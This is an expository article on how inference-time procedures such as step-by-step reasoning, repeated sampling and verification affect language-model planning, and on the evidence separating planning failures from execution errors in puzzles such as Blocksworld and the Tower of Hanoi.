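# Recovering a language model's plans at inference time: step-by-step reasoning, tree search and self-refinement

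## Two ways a language model can fail at planning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. People use such models for tasks that need a plan, such as repairing a program, proving a theorem or arranging a journey. A plan is an ordered set of steps that leads from a starting situation to a goal. When a model does badly at such a task, one remedy is to train it further. Another is to leave its weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and run a procedure, called a wrapper, around it while it answers. A wrapper may ask the model to write out its reasoning, draw many answers and keep one, search through partial solutions, or send the model back to correct a mistake.

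How much a wrapper can do depends on why the model failed. The model may have learned the right steps but made a mistake while producing them, or it may never have learned them, and the wrong answer can look the same in both cases. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates these two failures by defining planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out.

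### Two puzzles

Much of the evidence on wrappers comes from puzzles, because a short program can check every move. Two of them recur throughout the literature.

Blocksworld has a table, some coloured blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, gives the model the rules in plain English. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a held block down on the table, unstack a block from the top of another, or stack a held block on another. The hand must be empty before it takes a block, and a block must be clear, with nothing on top of it, before the hand can take it or stack another block on it. In one example, a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is to have orange on blue. The four-step plan is to unstack blue from orange, put blue down, pick up orange, and stack orange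 on blue.

A plan is valid if each action is legal when it is taken and the goal is satisfied after the last one, even if a shorter plan exists. On another problem in *PlanBench*, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a six-step plan where four steps would have been enough, and the checking program correctly counted it as a success.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and D disks of different sizes, all on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can move from the first peg to the third only when the other D − 1 disks are on the middle peg. So the solver moves those disks there, moves the largest, and then moves the D − 1 disks on top of it. If T(D) is the smallest number of moves, then T(D) = 2T(D − 1) + 1 with T(0) = 0, so T(D) = 2^D − 1.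 Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used both puzzles to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and the turns in between use the only legal move that leaves it in place. Blocksworld plans are shorter, but many moves are possible at each step, and finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every instance. Finding any valid plan is much easier, since one can put every block on the table and build up from there.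 A Blocksworld problem therefore requires more planning than a long Hanoi problem, which mostly tests execution.

### Training and inference

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. In the book's example, the token "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". In autoregressive generation, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each new token therefore depends on the prompt and on the model's earlier output, including any mistakes.

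Training works differently. In teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a correct response while the correct earlier tokens are in front of it. Whatever it would have written itself plays no part. If p is the prompt and r₁, r₂, …, r_L are the tokens of the correct response, training adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible:

log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + … + log P(r_L | p, r₁, …, r_{L−1})

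During training, the model predicts step three of the four-step Blocksworld plan above given the correct steps one and two. At inference, when someone is using the model, it predicts step three from whatever it wrote for those steps.

A model that writes one token at a time can, in principle, produce good plans. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A good enough next-token predictor can therefore reproduce any distribution over texts, including one that contains only perfect plans. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept this argument but ask two questions it leaves open: what happens at inference when the predictor is slightly wrong, and whether training produces a good predictor at all.

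### How small errors snowball

Suppose a problem has one correct answer, L steps long, and suppose that whenever all the earlier steps are right the model gets the next one wrong with probability ε. The first step is right with probability 1 − ε, the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and so on up to

P(all L steps correct) = (1 − ε)^L.

With ε = 0.01 and L = 200, this is 0.99^200, or about 0.13. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in the answer. The chance of an error-free answer halves roughly every 0.69/ε steps, or every 69 steps at a 1% error rate.

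Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls below a chosen value s, and get ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps. Cutting the per-step error rate ε from 1% to 0.1% makes this maximum length about ten times longer and raises the success rate on a 200-step task from 0.13 to 0.82.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model has a constant 1% chance of error on each move, its chance of a flawless solution is 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and about 3 in 100,000 with ten. A plot of accuracy against the number of disks would seem to show the model suddenly losing an ability, even though its error rate per move stayed the same.

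Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made this argument the best-known objection to autoregressive models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists its assumptions: errors occur at a constant rate, they are independent of one another, and the model cannot recover from them. Independence matters least, because ε above is already the error rate given no earlier errors, so the product follows from the chain rule. The constant rate is doubtful, since Sinha and colleagues found that error rates rose as a task went on, which makes failure more likely than the formula implies.

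Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that reliability usually falls more slowly with length than exponential decay predicts. On their account, only about 5% to 10% of tokens carry a substantial risk of error, and the rest become more predictable as text accumulates. If k of the n tokens are risky, the chance of a correct output is about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key is the large error rate on the risky tokens and e_non the small one on the others. Concentrating the errors does not help by itself. A 200-token answer with an error rate of 1% per token contains two errors on average, and its chance of being perfect is 0.99^200, or 0.13. If ten tokens carry all the risk, with an error rate of 20% each, the average is still two errors and the chance is 0.8^10, or 0.11. The improvement depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of risky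 tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues call their work a synthesis and note that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

The ability to recover from errors makes the biggest difference. Miranda proposes a model with two states, in which an on-track answer has a chance ε of going off track at each step and an off-track answer has a chance ρ of returning. In the long run, the answer is on track a fraction ρ/(ρ + ε) of the time. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, that is about 95%, however long the task. This model suits problems in which a corrected mistake does no lasting harm, such as Blocksworld, where the hand can pick up a misplaced block and put it in the right place. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test against measured success rates, and suggests that recovery would be made possible by a verifier, which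 is anything that judges whether a step or a solution is correct.

Compounding errors are an old worry in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. A car that has learned from recorded driving may drift a little, meet a view of the road that no recording contained, and drift further. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats language models as a special case of imitation learning and works out when quality should fall as the text gets longer. If the family of models being trained can represent the target exactly, next-token training with enough data gives a guarantee on quality that does not weaken with length. If the family cannot, any training method that adds up a loss for each token can produce a model that is worse than the best one in the family by a factor that grows at least in proportion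 to length. Whether errors compound therefore depends partly on what the model could fit in training and partly on how it generates text.

### A plan not carried out, and a plan never learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that the snowballing argument depends on the assumption that, after any correct beginning, the model's next step is very probably right. Such a model has in effect learned the plan but fails to execute it. A wrapper might then recover the plan by checking for errors, backtracking (returning to an earlier point) and trying another continuation. They mention tree search and feedback from the model on its own output as more elaborate ways of doing this. If a verifier catches every wrong step and allows one new attempt, with the same 1% chance of error, a step fails only once in 10,000 times and the 200-step success rate rises from 0.13 to 0.98.

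Bachmann and Nagarajan are more concerned that teacher forcing may never produce an accurate predictor. Some tasks need lookahead, which means working out later steps before committing to an earlier one. During training the model sees the correct early steps, and it can often use them as a shortcut to predict the later ones without learning how to choose the early ones. At inference the model has to guess the early steps itself. When training fails in this way, they write, "no post-hoc wrapper can salvage a plan out of the model".

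The paper's proof that the two failures are distinct (Proposition 4) uses two imaginary models. Both are given a graph in which d paths leave a start node and only one reaches the goal, and must list the nodes along that path.

- One model has learned only the shortcut. It picks the first node at random and then follows that path without a slip. It succeeds with probability 1/d at any length, and if someone gives it the correct first node it always succeeds. Its errors do not snowball.
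- The other model picks the correct next node with probability 1 − ε everywhere, including at the start. It has learned the plan, and it still fails on long paths because small errors accumulate.

With five paths and ε = 0.01, the shortcut model scores 0.20 on a path of 200 steps and the accurate model scores 0.13, so a single test at that length would wrongly rank the shortcut model higher. On a path of five steps, the shortcut model still scores 0.20, but the accurate model scores 0.95.

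The proposition shows that each failure can occur without the other, but not how often either occurs in practice. A real model may have both. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small models that behaved like the shortcut model on these graphs, and *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also treats the task as one where next-token training fails. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimization, since the network could represent the solution but next-token training does not find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan caution that they did not test very large models and that the failure may not extend to ordinary text.

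### What a wrapper contributes when it works

The claim that no wrapper can help the shortcut model is too strong if taken literally. If the model answers the five-path problem ten times, at least one answer is right with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89, and a program can keep any answer that ends at the goal. The combined system solves most problems, although the model is no better than before at choosing a path. The claim holds if it means that a wrapper cannot extract a plan from a model that has none. A wrapper's success is therefore weak evidence that the model had a plan. The success could have three quite different explanations.

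The model may already have been able to produce the right steps, and the wrapper brought them out with a better prompt or a second attempt. Researchers call this elicitation.

Written reasoning may help by adding computation. A standard model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token, so a longer output lets it do more computation and keep intermediate results. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can carry out a wider range of computations when they write a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before the answer). Sinha and colleagues gave models both a plan and the facts it required, then measured how many steps each model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. The experimenters supplied the plan,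 so the gain cannot have come from finding one. R1 had also received further training, though, so extra computation is not the only difference between the two models. Shojaee and colleagues note that reasoning models' better scores could reflect more computation at inference, abilities gained in training, or exposure to the test material.

Or the wrapper may have done the searching or checking itself. A program that encodes the rules of Blocksworld can reject illegal moves, and a search procedure can record dead ends and select the next branch to explore. Part of the planning then takes place outside the model, as in the five-path example.

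One wrapper can do all of these at once. Experimenters can begin to separate their effects by giving the unwrapped model the same number of tokens, replacing an outside verifier with the model's own judgement, or feeding the wrapper random proposals instead of the model's.

### Measuring success over several attempts

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by drawing n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If 2 out of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. Of the 120 ways to choose three answers, 56 include no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

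Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k measures how well a model does when an oracle picks the best of its k attempts. Their model Codex-S, which writes short programs, solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the test suite was used to select among them. Selecting the attempt with the model's highest average log-probability per token instead gave 44.5%, so most of the improvement depended on having the tests.

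Researchers often read pass@k as an upper bound on what a model can do, and Shojaee and colleagues use it that way. But a high value is weaker evidence of ability when guesses succeed easily. On the five-path problem, blind guessing gives a pass@10 of 0.89. Guessing has almost no chance of producing the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, so even one correct solution in a thousand attempts is good evidence that the model has either learned the procedure or memorised the moves.

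## Evidence that models hold plans they do not carry out

A wrong answer does not show whether the model had a plan, so researchers have to test for one indirectly. They can give the model the plan and see whether it still fails, or compare its errors with the pattern that small random slips would produce. They can also ask the model about its mistake in a new conversation, or look for signs of later steps in its internal activity.

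### Supplying the plan

If a model fails even when told every step, a missing plan cannot fully explain the failure. Sinha and colleagues built a task on this principle. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the experimenters name one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers, add them to a running total and report the result. In one example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) give a total of 57, and then "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring it to −39. The experimenters supply both the plan, as the words, and all the necessary knowledge, as the dictionary, so the model only has to execute the steps.

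The experimenters first named one word per turn and told the models to answer without written reasoning. They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, at sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

This falls far short of what accuracy on the first turn suggests. The earlier formula for the longest manageable task, or horizon, H = ln(s)/ln(p), gives 69 turns for an accuracy p of 99% per turn and a success rate s of 50%. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an average p of only about 95.5%. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

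Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Models seem to struggle to carry a value forward while doing something else.

The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 described earlier came from a second experiment, which measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the horizon formula held exactly, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude-4 Sonnet about one in 1,900.

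A network could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which probably cannot be done in parallel. None of the models could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it they could complete much longer chains.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but they are still less accurate on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional worlds in which one event must cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages fell to about a fifth of its short-task level. The score fell least when the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model has to both work out the design and carry it out, so the decline could come from either. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that such a decline is evidence of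 how a system will perform in use, but reveals little about the cause. It recommends testing the stages separately, using those results to predict the whole-task score, and then investigating the gap between the predicted and actual scores.

Supplying the plan can show that a model fails to carry it out even when it doesn't have to find it, but not that the model would have found the plan unaided. The dictionary task could not show this either, because it had no plan to find.

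### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall over a long task because the text gets longer, or because it contains the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the experimenters planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the planted errors increased. A possible explanation is that models learn to continue whatever pattern is in the prompt, which helps when the prompt contains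 good examples but hurts when it contains a run of wrong totals.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can have an ability without showing it. With the same weights and the same plan, the model gave better answers at turn 100 once the earlier errors were gone. Accuracy also improved when the experimenters let the model see only the most recent turns, although that works only because the task requires just the latest total.

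Reasoning models behaved differently. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may have helped. Asking Gemma3 to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors, so written reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

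An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records without written reasoning and number each answer. In 20 undisturbed runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then raised the number in one past answer, at about step 100, by ten. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

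After the planted error, the model still added one correctly each time. By Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, which ignores whether the previous total was right, it would have made no further mistakes. A wrapper may be able to stop self-conditioning just by removing old errors from the text, but to correct a wrong count it also needs the right value. In Serval's experiment, that value came from a program that kept its own count.

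The frequency of self-conditioning is harder to estimate outside such simple tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They caution that whether a step in these tasks is correct is a matter of judgement.

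### Choosing a move and updating the board

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. At each step, the model must choose a move and then work out the resulting position. They put the best strategy in the prompt and asked for both the move and the position, which let them see where errors arose. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other across one empty cell and must swap sides. A checker can slide forward or jump over a single checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

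OpenAI's o4-mini usually failed at Tower of Hanoi by choosing the wrong move. In Checkers Jumping it more often chose a correct move and then wrote down the board incorrectly, typically by leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, since the Hanoi disks already have numbers.

By the definitions used so far, both are execution errors, because the strategy was in the prompt. But the model still had to work out which move the strategy called for. A plan like "make any legal move that avoids a losing position" leaves much more to decide than a list of words to look up, which leaves nothing. So how much of a failure counts as execution depends on how detailed the supplied plan is.

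The two kinds of error can also occur together. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model has to sort a list by swapping neighbouring numbers. At [1, 3, 4, 2, 5] it swaps the 3 and the 4, which should give [1, 4, 3, 2, 5], but it writes [1, 4, 2, 3, 5]. The paper treats this as a failure to keep track of the list. The swap was also a bad choice, since 3 and 4 were already in the right order. Checking only whether each new list followed from the last would miss this planning mistake.

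Pushkin and Abbé also found strong evidence of a hidden ability. With 15 checkers of each colour, one step was especially difficult for GPT-5.2. The model got this step right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier and wrote several moves in a row, and every time when it started two steps earlier. The strategy and the rules were the same each time, so the model could clearly make the move, and changing the starting point was enough to elicit it.

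In Checkers Jumping, most steps had an error rate near zero, but a few had rates above 50%, and the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, which suggests that the difficulty came from the models more than from the puzzle. In Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks.

### Fitting a formula to the errors

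If a model knows the procedure but fails because small inaccuracies accumulate, its accuracy should fall in a regular way as the procedure gets longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) derive a formula for this decline in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They trace the errors to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much weight each earlier token gets.

Raju and Netrapalli compare the real network with an imaginary one that never makes a mistake. At each token, the internal vectors of the two networks differ slightly. The real network's output is correct as long as the length of this difference stays below some threshold τ. They take the largest difference during the answer and assume that it has q independent components, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²c², where c is the length of the task. They let the variance grow with the square of the task length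 because attention may make the same small error on many similar tokens, and such errors add up instead of cancelling.

The whole answer is correct if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². This gives

accuracy = P(χ²_q < q/(rc²)), with r = qσ²/τ²

where χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables. The formula has only two adjustable numbers. One is the noise level r, and the other is q, which Raju and Netrapalli interpret as the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q = 2, it simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, for r = 0.0001, with a constant and independent error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

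| Length c | Accumulating error | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more sharply than it would with a constant, independent error rate. Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant, independent rate fits their data poorly. They tested their own formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using a total of 200,000 prompts.

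In one task, the model had to write the first c moves of the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The disk labels were shuffled, so a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt supplied a rule for choosing the disk. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the predicted curve. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated random errors caused the collapse, not a failure of reasoning.

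The fit is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the supplied rule, because a formula with two adjustable parameters can match a fair number of the smooth curves that fall from 1 to 0. The paper reports that a version in which the variance grows only in proportion to length fits about equally well.

The formula failed completely in only one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition. It fitted again when the prompt made the model use a particular method digit by digit. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, the original errors came partly from the choice of method, which is closer to planning than to execution.

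Another prompt reduced the errors by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labeled each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Pro model with an ordinary prompt. The prompt did supply a method, but the method should help mainly by making the right digit easier to find.

### Asking about the mistake in a new conversation

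In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 would make a claim, defend it, and then admit when asked separately that the defence was false. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities.

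ChatGPT and GPT-4 each answered yes or no in the first word, before any working, more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. They then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and factored it as 13 × 745. When the experimenters asked the same model about each false claim in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

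Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these claims to stay consistent with an answer they had already given, rather than because they lacked the knowledge. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier text leads it into mistakes it could otherwise avoid. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first made the answers much more accurate. The models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

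In the new conversation, the correct reply to the questions about factors and flights was always "no", so a model that tended to say no would score well on recognition. Recognising a bad step is also very different from knowing a good plan. A model can see that no flight goes from K to G without being able to find a route. The experiment shows that the models failed to use knowledge they held, and it suggests that checking could help, but it does not show that they had the correct solution all along.

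### Looking inside the network

The most direct approach is to look for the plan in the network's internal activity, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from that activity. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on artificial school-mathematics problems, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The problems mentioned many quantities, only some of which were needed for the answer. Before the model began writing its solution, a probe could identify the needed quantities with high accuracy. The model had apparently worked out much of the solution's structure in advance.

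When the model calculated something unnecessary, the probe had often marked that quantity as needed before the model began writing. In those cases, the model seems to have followed a faulty plan rather than failed to follow a good one.

A probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they introduced "green",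 it wrote a line that led up to that word.

So the model had chosen a target word in advance and written the line towards it. This is lookahead, but it covers only one word in a single line, which is much less than an ordered series of moves. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, faces the same problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers why a model might answer questions about beliefs correctly but fail to act on them. The ability may be missing, it may be present but unused until something prompts it, or the model may represent the belief without connecting it to how it chooses actions. A successful probe is evidence against the ability being missing altogether, but it does not distinguish between the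 other two explanations. The book suggests altering the represented beliefs while a model plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to see whether its play changes.

Researchers could do a similar experiment on plans. They would take a run in which a model writes a wrong move, look for the correct move in its internal activity, and try to strengthen it until the output changed. If the output did change, that would be much better evidence of an unexecuted plan than a probe alone. Failure would be less conclusive, because the plan might exist in a form the method cannot detect.

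### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about planning and execution concerns a study in which Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at around seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper concludes that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

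Lawsen's (2025) reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. A long Hanoi solution takes up a lot of text, and some models' outputs include a note that they will stop early to save space. But by Lawsen's own estimate, at ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with about 12 disks, and the models failed with far fewer. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first illegal move usually came early. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255, an error that stopping early to save space would not explain.

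Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length does not explain these failures, though it may explain some on larger puzzles.

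Lawsen had a better argument for the view that the models knew what to do. When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several wrote a correct one, although Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. The program contains the complete method, so the knowledge was somewhere in the model. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, and a model might reproduce it from memory without using it to choose moves.

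Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt for both Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and accuracy did not improve. They saw this as a further weakness in the models, since following instructions ought to be easier than finding a solution. Sinha and colleagues instead infer that the models knew the correct plan but failed to execute it, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong. If execution was the limit, we would not expect supplying the plan to help. But the lack of improvement shows only that execution fails at that size, and we would see the same result if the model had no plan of its own.

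Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. The temperature-zero result rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not execution errors, because a model can misread a disk's position just as easily without random sampling.

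Another of their findings is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the execution argument, in which every move carries the same risk of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the risk were constant, the first error would come at about the same point however many disks there were. A larger stack may be harder to keep track of, or the model may have approached the larger puzzle differently.

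Even so, failed execution is the better explanation for most of the Hanoi results. The rule for each move is simple, the models can state it, and Raju and Netrapalli saw the same collapse even when they gave the models the rule. Researchers have since solved a million-step Hanoi puzzle by using a separate model call for each move and taking votes (described in a later section).

The River Crossing results are evidence against the claim that models hold plans they do not carry out. In this puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues originally included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which Lawsen pointed out are impossible. They removed those cases but noted that models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes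 only 11 moves. The same models could complete the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings but little planning, because two pairs cross and one pair comes back until everyone is over. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, so the rule is never broken. The model did worst on much smaller problems, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work and it has to search for one.

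Two copies of the model also took turns at the Tower of Hanoi, and the pair began to struggle with only four disks. In most runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They carried out each move correctly but lacked a plan that both could follow to the end.

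## Step-by-step reasoning

The simplest wrapper changes only the prompt, so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this with worked examples. Prompts at the time usually contained a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues added reasoning between each example question and its answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the prompt works through 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. The model wrongly answered 27 when the example left out the reasoning, but when the example included it, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

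Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples were not essential. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then gave it back the whole text with a second prompt asking for the final answer. The table gives accuracy on two sets of school word problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K, for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's PaLM 540B.

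| Prompt | MultiArith, text-davinci-002 | GSM8K, text-davinci-002 | GSM8K, PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Examples with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% | 56.9% |

The scores are now outdated, but the comparison is still informative. The phrase contains no information about how to solve a word problem, yet it helped more than a set of solved examples. The models could evidently do much of this reasoning already but did not when they answered immediately.

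Some of the early gains came from the format of the answers. On a yes-or-no puzzle about coin flips, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% without the phrase, far below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because many replies were not a plain yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues reworded the request for the answer, the model scored 53.8% without the phrase and 87.8% with it, a gain of 34 points instead of 79. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, the phrase raised the score by 42 points with the original wording but lowered it by two with the new one.

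Wei and colleagues saw gains from written reasoning steps only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The researchers also read 50 wrong answers from LaMDA 137B. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, with an arithmetic error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% contained serious misunderstandings or incoherent reasoning.

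### A planning problem answered both ways

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is on the table beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model that answers directly has to begin with the first action, which is to unstack C from A, and then put C on the table. The goal includes A on B, so a plausible next move is to pick up A and stack it on B. Both actions are legal, but B then cannot go onto C until A comes off again. To avoid this, the model has to determine, before it writes the third action, that A must move last.

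A step-by-step answer might begin with the goal arrangement (C at the bottom, B on C and A on B) and the conclusion that B has to move before A. It could then list each action with the resulting position.

| Action | Position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
| Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| Pick up B | B in the hand, A and C on the table |
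| Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| Pick up A | A in the hand, B on C |
| Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

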